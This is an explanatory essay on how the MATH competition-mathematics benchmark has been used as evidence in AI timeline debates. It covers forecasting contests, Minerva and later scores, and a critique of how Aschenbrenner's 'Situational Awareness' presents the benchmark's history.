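# The MATH Benchmark as Evidence in Arguments About AI Timelines

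## 2021: the benchmark and the first forecasts

MATH is a fixed set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, with known answers, that researchers use as a benchmark to compare AI systems. A group centred at UC Berkeley released it in March 2021, and the best language model they tried got 6.9% of the test problems right. That summer, one of the group consulted forecasters, who predicted that the best score in mid-2025 would be about 50%. The best score passed 50% within sixteen months of the release. Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, closed on 1 January 2025 with the answer 94.8%.

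Some people drew conclusions from that rise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no settled definition. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay "Situational Awareness" (2024) used the MATH paper as an example of experts underestimating AI, uses the term to mean an AI that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. A forecast of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive is called an AI timeline. In *Personal Forecasting Retrospective*, for example, a forecaster moved the median of his timeline earlier, to about 2050, and cited progress on MATH as one reason. How strongly the rise supports such conclusions depends partly on what people expected in 2021 and why.

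### Problems and scoring

The problems in MATH come from American contests such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the harder AIME, which have tested the country's strongest young mathematicians for decades. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) split the problems into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, each with a full written solution. Earlier datasets consisted mostly of formal proofs or routine calculations (divide 1136975704 by -142121963), and large models already did well on the calculations. Most MATH problems can't be solved with a standard school method, so the solver has to find an approach first. The benchmark's full name, Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics, refers to the rules of thumb people use to do this.

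MATH covers seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, and precalculus. Each problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5 relative to others in its subject, so a level 5 prealgebra problem may be easier than a mid-level precalculus one. The first problems of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, and AIME problems are level 5. Diagrams are written as drawing code, so text-only models can attempt geometry.

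One of the problems asks for the minimum value of (a² + b²)/(a − b), where a and b are positive real numbers with a > b and ab = 8. No formula applies directly. The trick is to notice that a² + b² equals (a − b)² + 2ab, which here is (a − b)² + 16. Dividing by a − b gives (a − b) + 16/(a − b), a sum of two positive numbers whose product is always 16. Such a sum is at least twice the square root of the product, so the minimum is 8, reached when a − b = 4.

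A program scores only the final answer, which it extracts from a marked box and compares with the reference answer, allowing for harmless differences of format (0.5 counts as 1/2, and units are optional). It gives no partial credit for a good method if a slip makes the answer wrong, and it gives full marks for a correct answer even if the method is bad. On the problem above, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote a string of inequalities that do not follow from one another, boxed 8, and got full marks. Some of the few per cent that models scored in 2021 probably came this way.

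### Model and human scores

Hendrycks and colleagues tested versions of GPT-2 and its much larger successor, GPT-3, and got scores between about 3% and 6.9%. They trained four sizes of GPT-2 on AMPS, a 23-gigabyte set of practice exercises they had assembled for the purpose, and then on the MATH training problems. The smallest, with 0.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training), scored 5.4%. The largest, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.9% overall, with about 15% on level 1 problems and 4% on level 5. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 5.2%, but it had no special training and was given only eight example problems with answers before each attempt, so its score is a poor guide to the effect of size.

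Two other results in the paper look more important now than they could have in 2021. One is that the smallest GPT-2 model, trained on AMPS, scored slightly higher than a GPT-3 model with 130 times as many parameters that had trained only on the MATH problems. So there was at least one cheap way to raise scores without making models bigger.

In another test, the researchers had the largest GPT-2 model write out a full solution before its answer, a technique now known as chain of thought, and accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that early mistakes led to more mistakes later in the solution. They said written steps could in principle raise accuracy once models overcame this problem, but in 2021 that was still a hope. Even when a GPT-2 model received an entire worked solution except the final answer, it answered correctly only about 40% of the time.

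To compare models with humans, the group drew 20 test problems at random and gave six university students an hour to solve them without a calculator. The easiest problem was to find the number other than 15 whose square is 225, and the hardest involved minimising a sum of nested square roots. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, one who was indifferent to it got 13, and two who liked it got 14 and 15. Two students with strong competition records, one of them a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, each got 18.

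These figures (40% for an ordinary computer scientist, 90% for an expert) are much less firm than people have since implied by quoting them as human baselines. All six participants were computer science students. Four had co-written the paper, and the other two were friends or acquaintances. With only 20 problems, a score of 18 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 70% to 97%, and a score of 8 with one from 22% to 61%. The time limit matters too. The gold medallist's two errors were slips of arithmetic, and Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at 100% in theory, given enough time. They offered the exercise as a rough indication only. It does show that the problems were hard for educated adults under time pressure, and that the researchers would have considered a machine score of 40% impressive.

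### The 10³⁵ extrapolation

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach that 40%, assuming that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of model size. The figure follows from the GPT-2 scores. Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters is a fifteenfold increase, or 1.18 orders of magnitude (OOMs, each a tenfold increase). Accuracy rose by 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points per OOM. Getting from the larger model's 6.9% to 40% takes another 33.1 points, which at that rate requires about 26 more OOMs. Adding those to 1.5 billion, or 10⁹·², gives about 10³⁵ parameters. GPT-3 was nearly 24 OOMs short of this.

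The estimate of 10³⁵ parameters is very uncertain. With 5,000 test problems, each score has a sampling error of about a third of a percentage point, so the true gap between the models could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.4 points. The same calculation with those limits gives required sizes from about 10²⁵ to more than 10⁷⁵ parameters. The straight line is also a guess. Accuracy must stay between 0% and 100%, so a curve that starts flat and steepens towards the middle is just as natural a choice. A logistic curve through the same two scores reaches 40% at around 10¹⁹ parameters, sixteen orders of magnitude fewer than the straight line.

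Even 10¹⁹ parameters was tens of millions of times the size of GPT-3. On any of these readings, nobody was going to reach 40% simply by building a larger GPT-2, and Hendrycks and colleagues inferred no more than that. They wrote in the abstract that increasing budgets and parameter counts would be impractical for achieving strong mathematical reasoning "if scaling trends continue", and that progress would likely need new algorithms from the wider research community. They came closest to giving a date in the body of the paper, where they remarked that larger versions of the Transformers of the day (the type of neural network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3) would not solve the task in the foreseeable future, again if trends continued. They did not predict when anyone would find the new algorithms, or say that the search would be long.

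The condition was easy to leave out when describing the paper. Clark (2021), in *Import AI 240*, a widely read newsletter, introduced MATH that same month as "unbeatable" and told readers that "we're a long, long way from solving it". He had reason to welcome a hard test because, by his account, one language benchmark after another (SQuAD, GLUE, SuperGLUE) had stopped being difficult as models grew, whereas scale did not seem to help on MATH. But at least one person told the Berkeley group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do, and Jacob Steinhardt, who led the group and co-wrote the paper, had worried about the same thing.

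### The Hypermind contest

Steinhardt's group also commissioned professional forecasters to answer six questions, which he described in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, published on his blog, Bounded Regret, in August 2021. Two questions were about geopolitics, and four were about AI capabilities, each using a different benchmark. The benchmarks were MATH; MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, college and professional knowledge; Something Something v2, a test of video recognition; and a version of the image-recognition test CIFAR-10 in which an adversary alters the pictures to fool the model. For each benchmark, the forecasters predicted the best score on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* describes the best score as the highest accuracy credibly claimed for any machine-learning system by the date in question.

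The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Entrants submitted a forecast distribution, meaning their probabilities over all the possible scores. Each distribution has a median, which the true score is as likely to be above as below, and a 90% interval, which should contain the true score nine times in ten if the forecaster is well calibrated. A badly wrong median doesn't discredit a forecaster who had admitted to being very unsure, but a result outside the 90% interval means the forecaster misjudged their uncertainty.

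Hypermind typically pays forecasters by a proper scoring rule, under which they do best on average by reporting what they believe. In the simplest case, a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p, and the penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. The expected penalty is then q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest exactly when p = q. The same idea extends to forecasts of whole probability distributions.

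The incentives were well structured but small. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool spread over the four dates, with more money for the later ones. Steinhardt estimated that this came to about $80 per person per benchmark, with 60 to 70 participants. The platform also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter on some questions, as Steinhardt acknowledged a year later in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, so the recorded intervals may have been narrower than the forecasters' real ones. Because forecasters were competing for a fixed pool, they had little reason to explain their predictions, and few did.

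The crowd's median forecast for MATH was 12.7% for June 2022, then about 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, with each figure roughly 1.5 to 1.7 times the one before. This was a bold forecast compared with the paper's straight-line extrapolation. At 1.3 points per order of magnitude, going from 6.9% to 12.7% would have required models some 35,000 times larger within a year, and nobody was planning to build them. The forecasters must have been counting on better methods, or on MATH following other benchmarks that were beaten sooner than expected, but so little of their reasoning is on record that it is hard to say which.

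The forecasts surprised Steinhardt. No model had yet scored above 6.9% on MATH, and he had expected it to stay hard for the near future. He wrote that even his own wide range of predictions for 2025 might not have included 50%. He would be impressed by a system that solved more than half of the problems, and much more impressed by one that solved 80%. The trend in the crowd's forecasts reached 80% by about 2028, which he said "still just seems wild to me". Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good record who entered the contest himself, thought Steinhardt should not defer to the crowd. Lifland expected slower progress on MATH than the crowd did and pointed out that anybody could submit a forecast. Steinhardt nonetheless assumed that the forecasters were right and he was wrong, and said that he now expected more progress in AI over the next four years than he had before.

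## 2022 and 2023: the jump to 50% and what forecasters learned from it

The first Hypermind question on MATH resolved on 30 June 2022. The same day, Google announced Minerva, a language model that solved 50.3% of the test problems. That was about four times the crowd's median forecast for that date and almost as high as its forecast for June 2025.

### How Minerva worked

Minerva began as PaLM, a general-purpose language model that Google had trained in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe how they continued the training on mathematical text. They collected 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about half from web pages containing formulas and half from scientific papers. Programs for cleaning up web pages often strip out mathematical notation, so the team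 wrote one that kept it. The new text was about 5% as large as PaLM's original training data, and the largest model was trained on only 26 billion tokens of it.

The researchers showed Minerva four worked examples before each test problem, and it wrote out its steps before answering. This technique, called chain of thought, had lowered GPT-2's accuracy on MATH in 2021, but it had raised the accuracy of PaLM, a far larger model, by about 40 points on a set of grade-school word problems.

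The researchers also used majority voting. They had the largest model write 64 solutions to each problem, with some randomness so that the solutions differed, and submitted the most common final answer. This helps because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Suppose a model finds the right answer 30% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. One attempt will usually fail. In 64 attempts, though, the right answer will come up about 19 times and any one wrong answer about 6 times at most, so the vote almost always succeeds. If the model makes one particular mistake more often than it gets the problem right, voting makes failure nearly certain. Voting over 64 solutions also takes 64 times as much computation per problem as a single attempt.

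| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

(The two smaller models voted over 256 solutions.)

### Scale or new methods

The straight line behind the 10³⁵ estimate rises 1.3 points per order of magnitude (OOM) of parameters. The largest PaLM has about 2.6 OOMs more parameters than the largest GPT-2, so the line predicts a score of about 10% for it, close to its actual score of 8.8%. The match is partly luck, since GPT-2 had trained on MATH's own training problems, and scores within the PaLM family rose faster than 1.3 points per OOM. But even a straight line through the two larger PaLM models doesn't reach 40% until about 10¹⁸ parameters, a size that was also far from feasible.

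Minerva beat the 2021 line by 40 points. There is no single correct share of the gain to credit to scale, because the new methods helped bigger models more and the split therefore depends on which is counted first. Going from 8 to 540 billion parameters adds 7 points to PaLM's score without the new methods. Training the largest PaLM on mathematical text then adds 25 points and voting another 17, so in this order the methods account for nearly all of the gain. If the methods are counted first, they raise the smallest PaLM from 1.5% to 25.4%, and the same increase in size then adds 25 points. Neither scale nor the new methods came near 50% alone.

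Tracking only model size would have badly misled a forecaster. When each model gave one answer per problem, the smallest Minerva model scored 14.1% on MATH and the largest PaLM model scored 8.8%, even though the Minerva model had about a sixtieth as many parameters.

Hendrycks and colleagues were right that scale alone wasn't enough, but the additions needed turned out to be modest. Lewkowycz and colleagues call the training dataset their main novelty, and other researchers had already published chain of thought and majority voting. In Google's announcement of Minerva, Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) noted a common belief that solving such problems would require major advances in architecture and training, outside tools such as a Python interpreter, or even "a more profound paradigm shift". But Minerva had the same basic architecture as PaLM and used no tools.

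The score could have overstated the model's ability in two obvious ways. First, the model could have reached correct answers through bad reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues read the middle-sized model's solutions to 100 problems and estimated that this was true of about 8% of its correct answers, rising to 30% at level 5. Second, the training data could have contained test problems or close copies, which is known as contamination. They took the 100 problems on which the model's sampled answers agreed most often on the correct one, searched for them in the mathematical web pages used for training, and found none. They also changed the wording or numbers in twenty problems and saw no clear drop in accuracy.

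Twenty problems is a small sample, and the search didn't cover PaLM's original training text. But Minerva also did reasonably well on Poland's national mathematics exam, where the largest model scored 65% and the mid-sized one scored 57%, the national average in 2021. It's hard to see how memorising MATH would have produced those scores.

### The results of the first year

Steinhardt reviewed the contest in July 2022. The crowd had underestimated progress on three of the four AI benchmarks and overestimated it on the fourth.

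| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with an adversary | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the questions independent, two or more misses out of four would happen about one time in twenty. The CIFAR-10 result was four points below the forecast but inside the 90% interval. It somewhat worried Steinhardt because it suggested that robustness, a safety property, was improving slowly while capabilities improved quickly, so the field might get powerful systems before reliable ones. A shortfall of that size on one benchmark is weak evidence for that concern, but it does count against any general rule that AI progress exceeds forecasts.

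If the MATH forecast had been judged a day earlier, on 29 June, the crowd would have looked too optimistic, because the best published score was still about 7%. *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls progress on MATH "lumpy" because so much of it came from one paper. But a model that could beat the forecast was already available to the public, though nobody had published its score. When Lewkowycz and colleagues tested that model, OpenAI's davinci-002, it scored 19.1%.

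The longer forecasts would still have been wrong if Minerva had come out a day later, in July 2022 instead of June. The crowd had predicted 21% for June 2023.

Steinhardt had some evidence that the forecasters' error wasn't just due to a lack of skill or to low effort for $80 each. He had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the best MATH score in 2026. They used software that put no limit on the width of their distributions, but Minerva's score still reached about the 75th percentile of their forecast four years early. Lifland, a Samotsvety member, had also done badly in the Hypermind contest, and thought 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even with a better interface.

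Steinhardt also argued that the median machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the crowd. His main evidence was that he had done worse himself, even though he generally expected faster progress than his colleagues did. None of those colleagues had registered a forecast, so he was relying on an informal impression of what they would have predicted, which is weak evidence. A year later he partly changed his mind.

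### Wider distributions

A commenter on Steinhardt's review thought that the forecasters should have been much less certain. By 2021, researchers had tried only a few models on MATH and had put little effort into improving their scores, so the low scores were weak evidence of what was possible. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. The commenter would have put the chance of an 80% score on MATH above 5%, but admitted that this was hindsight.

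Lifland agreed that he had neglected the base rate. He pointed to SuperGLUE, a language benchmark on which models passed the human score in about a year and a half. But people thought of LAMBADA and SuperGLUE as examples after MATH had surprised them, and a proper base rate would also include the benchmarks on which scores barely moved.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, comes closer to a fair sample because it pooled the questions from a whole tournament. It checked where each result fell in the crowd's forecast distribution. If forecasters are neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic, and are appropriately confident, the results should be spread evenly over the percentiles. The test found no evidence of an uneven spread. So I'd read the commenter's lesson narrowly, as a reason to leave plenty of room for high scores on a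 new language benchmark that few people have seriously tried, and not as a reason to raise every AI forecast.

### Steinhardt's forecast for 2023

Steinhardt responded to the miss by publishing his own forecast in July 2022 and explaining the reasoning behind it. His research group spent an hour on the forecast. If scores kept rising at their average rate since 2021, they would reach about 85% by June 2023, but progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a first big jump. If progress slowed to 60% of the earlier pace, the score would be 71%.

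The group also listed ways to improve on Minerva and estimated the gain from each. The most promising was a better way of choosing among sampled solutions. Lewkowycz and colleagues had estimated that on at least 68% of problems, the middle-sized model produced a correct answer with proper reasoning at least once in 256 attempts, but voting picked the right answer on only 43%. Steinhardt could easily imagine a gain of 8 points from better selection, and up to 25. He added about 5 points for more training on mathematics, 3 to 5 for better chain of thought, and 4 if somebody trained a model like PaLM on an amount of text better suited to its size. He put the chance of no significant progress at 12%. After adjusting slightly towards the Metaculus crowd, he forecast a median of 73%, with a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%.

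The best eligible score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. It came from "Let's Verify Step by Step", in which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt attributed about 11 points of the gain to GPT-4 being larger and better trained than Minerva. He attributed another 8 to training the model on solutions it had written to the training problems and that had reached correct answers. Lightman and colleagues had intended this step only as formatting. He subtracted a point because they had used much less mathematical text than Google. These are guesses, since OpenAI had published few details of how it trained GPT-4.

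His list had held up fairly well, though he had forgotten that new models would train on more data as well as being larger. The forecast is only modest evidence for his method, because it covered just two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, and the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters also did better than he did on MATH, with a narrower distribution that still contained the result, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range.

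The rules excluded two higher scores. Lightman and colleagues gained about 10 more points by training a second model to judge solutions, but they used test problems in that training. A model trained on test problems may be recalling them, so the score no longer measures how well it handles new ones.

Scores that relied on calculators or code didn't count either. By August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could run programs had reached 84.3%. A commenter who had helped collect the human scores defended the exclusion, saying that the contests ban calculators, the students had worked without them, and a short script can solve many AIME problems by trying a thousand possible answers. Another commenter objected that a calculator runs on the same hardware as the model, so banning it is artificial. The rule makes sense for comparing mathematical reasoning over time, but it leaves out much of what AI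 can do with tools.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test of forecasters, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were domain experts and superforecasters (generalist forecasters with strong measured records). They made predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to persuade one another where they disagreed. One question was what the best MATH score would be in 2024.

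The superforecasters' initial 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, barely above Minerva's recent score. They later raised it, and the experts' final median was 80%. Steinhardt thought the experts might have started out better simply because they had heard about Minerva in time. He ranked them above the superforecasters and the Hypermind crowd. His low opinion of experts in 2022 had been based on hallway conversations, and he became more optimistic about experts in general, provided that they make formal forecasts and have some incentive to get them right.

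By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
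| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An event with a 21.4% chance happens about one time in five, so the MATH result alone is only weak evidence against the experts. The results of all four questions together are stronger evidence against both groups, especially the superforecasters. Multiplying the probabilities each group gave the four outcomes yields about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. Those figures exaggerate the failure, because better language models drove all four results, and a forecaster who missed that trend would get all four questions wrong.

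Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

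The institute had hoped to use near-term accuracy to judge whose views on long-term risks to trust, but it found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were about the rest of the century. The accuracy scores covered hydrogen prices as well as AI benchmarks, so this is an imprecise test of whether good AI forecasters have better views on AI risk. Still, the result doesn't support the claim that a good forecast about MATH makes someone's views on the distant future more trustworthy.

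### How far to move a timeline

*Language models surprised us* argues that most experts had underestimated language models and predicts that they would do so again. Its main reason is spending on training. Both groups in the tournament expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million, whereas Planned Obsolescence predicted that one would pass $1 billion by 2025. The post gives no date for AGI. It asks researchers to register forecasts of what AI will do in the real world as well as on benchmarks.

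The post also cites surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that asks machine-learning experts when AI will reach various milestones. Experts in the 2016 survey expected language abilities to arrive later than they did, and progress in games and robotics to come sooner. This weakens the case for treating MATH as a sample of AI progress in general. A commenter on the post who had looked through the dataset thought that many of the problems were routine and that the students had scored badly because they were short of time. If he was right, forecasters were surprised partly because they had overestimated how hard the test was.

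Before Minerva, Lifland gave transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) a bit more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. Afterwards, he gave it about a 20% chance by 2036, and his median moved to about 2050. MATH was only one of his reasons. He had also reconsidered his reluctance to accept short timelines and read the work of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected AGI much sooner. His forecast for mathematics changed much more, with his median for an Olympiad gold medal moving from 2047 to 2033. AI reached that level in 2025, eight years before his revised median.

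One reader suggested to Lifland that human-level AI would probably also come sooner than expected, since the forecasts had all erred in the same direction. Lifland didn't want to rely so heavily on a few data points. He thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average AI question, but an earlier analysis of Metaculus forecasts had found weak evidence that people expected too much progress. He also called his method brittle because he had no clear model of which abilities AI still lacked, so he adjusted his timeline based on how surprised he felt. He suspected that very few people had a model good enough to do better.

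## 2024: Aschenbrenner's argument and the objections to it

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, according to The New Atlantis, and he then founded an investment fund for AGI. That June he published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay arguing that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027, and that AI far smarter than any human would follow by the end of the decade.

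Axios pointed out in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* that Aschenbrenner, as an AI investor, had a stake in the subject, and that most experts did not expect AGI to develop from the language models of the time. Both points are reasons to check his evidence, though neither shows that he was wrong.

### The argument step by step

The case for 2027 is in the essay's first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. Aschenbrenner doesn't number his premises, but they amount to this:

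1. The researchers who released MATH in 2021 thought that solving it would take fundamental breakthroughs.
2. Forecasts of progress on it were low.
3. Scores rose from about 5% to 50% in about a year, and to over 90% by 2024.
4. Sceptics have repeatedly said that deep learning would never do something, and have soon turned out to be wrong.
5. Models get reliably better with each OOM of effective compute, which means training compute multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms.
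6. Effective compute will grow about as much in the four years after GPT-4 as it did between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and developers will keep finding ways to make models more useful.
7. The last such jump took AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler, so another one could bring AGI by 2027.

In Aschenbrenner's argument, MATH is one of several examples of sceptics being wrong. Forecasters with money at stake expected models to take about four years to score 50%, but models reached that score in less than one. This example responds to readers who think AGI by 2027 sounds too fast to take seriously. The forecast itself rests on estimates of computing power and efficiency, which would be much the same if nobody had ever built the benchmark.

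Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" at the start of the chapter. Near the end he says "We are on course" for it, but immediately warns that the error bars are large. MATH is much better evidence that AGI by 2027 is plausible than that we are on course for it.

### Counting OOMs

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
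| Efficiency of algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |

Aschenbrenner puts the trend at about half an OOM a year for compute and another half for algorithms. Four years at that rate gives four OOMs, one fewer than his best guess. The end of 2027 is nearly five years after GPT-4's release, which explains most of the difference. Otherwise, reaching five OOMs requires a training cluster costing $100 billion or more. He calls that plausible and thinks a cluster costing tens of billions is very likely. At the bottom of his range, three OOMs, the next jump would be clearly smaller than the last.

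He calls a third kind of progress "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has. His first example is chain of thought, which he thinks helps more on mathematics and reasoning problems than a tenfold increase in compute. Further training after GPT-4's release raised its MATH score from about 50% to 72%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that better training and tools raised GPT-4's success on a set of tasks for AI agents from 5% to nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner gives no total in OOMs for unhobbling because he finds it hard to measure on the same scale as compute.

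Aschenbrenner expects the largest gain of this kind to come from letting models think for longer. In 2024, models could use a few hundred tokens of reasoning productively, which he compares to a person thinking for a few minutes. Millions of tokens would be like several months of work. In the board game Hex, about 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of extra computation while playing can replace one OOM of training. He conjectures that language models might behave the same way, in which case four OOMs more thinking would be worth about three OOMs of training, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

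Aschenbrenner also uses MATH to illustrate progress in algorithms. He estimates that the cost of scoring about 50% on it fell a thousandfold in under two years. According to his notes, GPT-4 was about 20 times cheaper to run than Minerva, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was about 30 times cheaper than GPT-4. Multiplying those factors gives 600, not 1,000, but he chose both cautiously, and list prices alone made Flash 57 to 85 times cheaper than GPT-4. The drop is very large on either figure, but it concerns the cost of running a model, and his forecast also requires training to become more efficient. He acknowledges that the two may not improve at the same rate. Prices also depend on hardware and profit margins.

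None of these estimates shows how many OOMs AGI requires. In an addendum, Aschenbrenner argues that people should spread their uncertainty over OOMs instead of years, and that AGI is most likely this decade because AI is passing through OOMs unusually quickly. If AGI will take up to 15 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-4, with every amount in that range equally likely, then five OOMs by 2027 give a one-in-three chance of AGI. If the range goes up to 30 OOMs, the chance is one in six. MATH scores don't show which range is right, so Aschenbrenner relies on the comparison with a growing child to suggest that five will be enough.

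### What the essay gets wrong about MATH

Aschenbrenner is right that scores rose far faster than people had forecast, but he describes the forecasts inaccurately. He writes that "a survey of ML researchers predicted minimal progress over the coming years". The graph beside this sentence shows the Hypermind contest among professional forecasters, not a survey of researchers. Steinhardt had said only that the median researcher would probably have done worse, and the caption to Aschenbrenner's graph omits the "probably".

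In a footnote, Aschenbrenner supports the supposed survey with Steinhardt's remark that at least one person had called the dataset pointless, and he adds the words "ML researcher colleague" to the quotation in square brackets.

"Minimal progress" is also wrong, because the crowd forecast a score of 52% by June 2025, more than seven times the best score when the forecast was made.

Aschenbrenner quotes the 2021 paper fairly, including the condition "if scaling trends continue", but "fundamental new breakthroughs" is his own phrase. The paper called for "new algorithmic advancements". He also gives the best score in 2021 as about 5%, which was GPT-3's score, but a smaller model had reached 6.9%.

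*AI trends relative to AI predictions*, a short post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, identifies the forecasters only as "researchers" and includes only their forecast for 2022. It leaves out the sevenfold rise they had predicted by 2025.

The mistake about who made the forecasts affects the argument, because expert surveys are among the main evidence against short timelines. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critique published by Lawfare, cites a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that work like their own would be automated by 2060. If AI researchers had also forecast progress on MATH badly, that would be a good reason to distrust this survey. But the MATH forecasters were generalists who stood to win about $80 each, so their failure is a weaker reason. The AI Impacts surveys provide better evidence for distrust, because their respondents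 expected language abilities to arrive later than they did, but Aschenbrenner doesn't use that evidence here.

### The score above 90%

The score above 90% came from a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised for mathematics. Wccftech's *Google's Special Secret A.I. Model Is Likely To Beat You* (2024) reports that the model scored 80.6% with one attempt per problem. It reached 91.1% when it generated 256 solutions to each problem and submitted one of them.

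The "rm" in rm@256, Google's label for the higher score, stands for reward model, a second model that rates solutions. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Alibaba trained one. The team collected six solutions to each problem and labelled each by whether its final answer was correct. It then trained the reward model on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. If the correct solution scores r₁ and the incorrect one r₂, the penalty is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The penalty is close to zero when the correct solution scores much higher and grows when it scores lower. A good reward model can pick out a correct answer that appears only a few times among many attempts, which majority voting would miss.

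| System | One attempt | Choosing with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.7% | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, specialised | 80.6% | 91.1% (256 solutions) |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 81.1% | |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 72 billion parameters | 85.9% | 89.8% (8 solutions) |
| The same model running Python code | 88.1% | 92.9% (8 solutions) |

Synthedia's newsletter article *Google Gemini 1.5 and Flash LLMs Show Significant Advances Hidden in Research* gives the score for the ordinary Gemini 1.5 Pro, and says it is unclear how much of the improvement came from extra training and how much from extra computation. Judging roughly from the one-attempt score, specialisation added about 13 points and choosing among 256 solutions added about 10 more, although the specialised model may also have spent longer on each attempt.

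So MATH was "basically solved" in June 2024 only for a specialised system that could make hundreds of attempts, and that system got one problem in five wrong on a single try. Aschenbrenner was only a few months early, since the best reported score had reached 94.8% by the end of the year. But the way Google got past 90% is better evidence for unhobbling than for gains from larger training runs.

### The choice of examples

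Forecasters in the Hypermind contest underestimated progress on MATH more than on any other benchmark. For June 2022, their forecasts were too low by about 12 points on average across the four benchmarks, but by only 3 points when MATH is excluded. Aschenbrenner discusses MATH and MMLU but leaves out the other two, which tested how well models recognized videos and altered images.

Aschenbrenner's best defence is that MATH and MMLU are the relevant tests. An AI researcher reads, reasons and writes code, and both tests are closer to that work than recognising altered pictures is. This is a good reply, but better language models drove progress on both tests, so the two results are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

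His list of mistaken sceptics has a similar weakness. In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterm exam by 2029, but GPT-4 did so two months later. Aschenbrenner also cites failed predictions by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. These cases show that confident sceptics can be proved wrong very quickly, but not how often sceptics are wrong, because nobody has counted the predictions that held up.

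Kannegieter says this account misrepresents deep learning's record, and lists problems that had lasted for years. GPT-4 got fewer than 10% of arithmetic problems right once the numbers had five digits. On ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the best model scored 43% in July 2024, against a human average of 84%. Models also still made things up. He concludes that language models can't reason.

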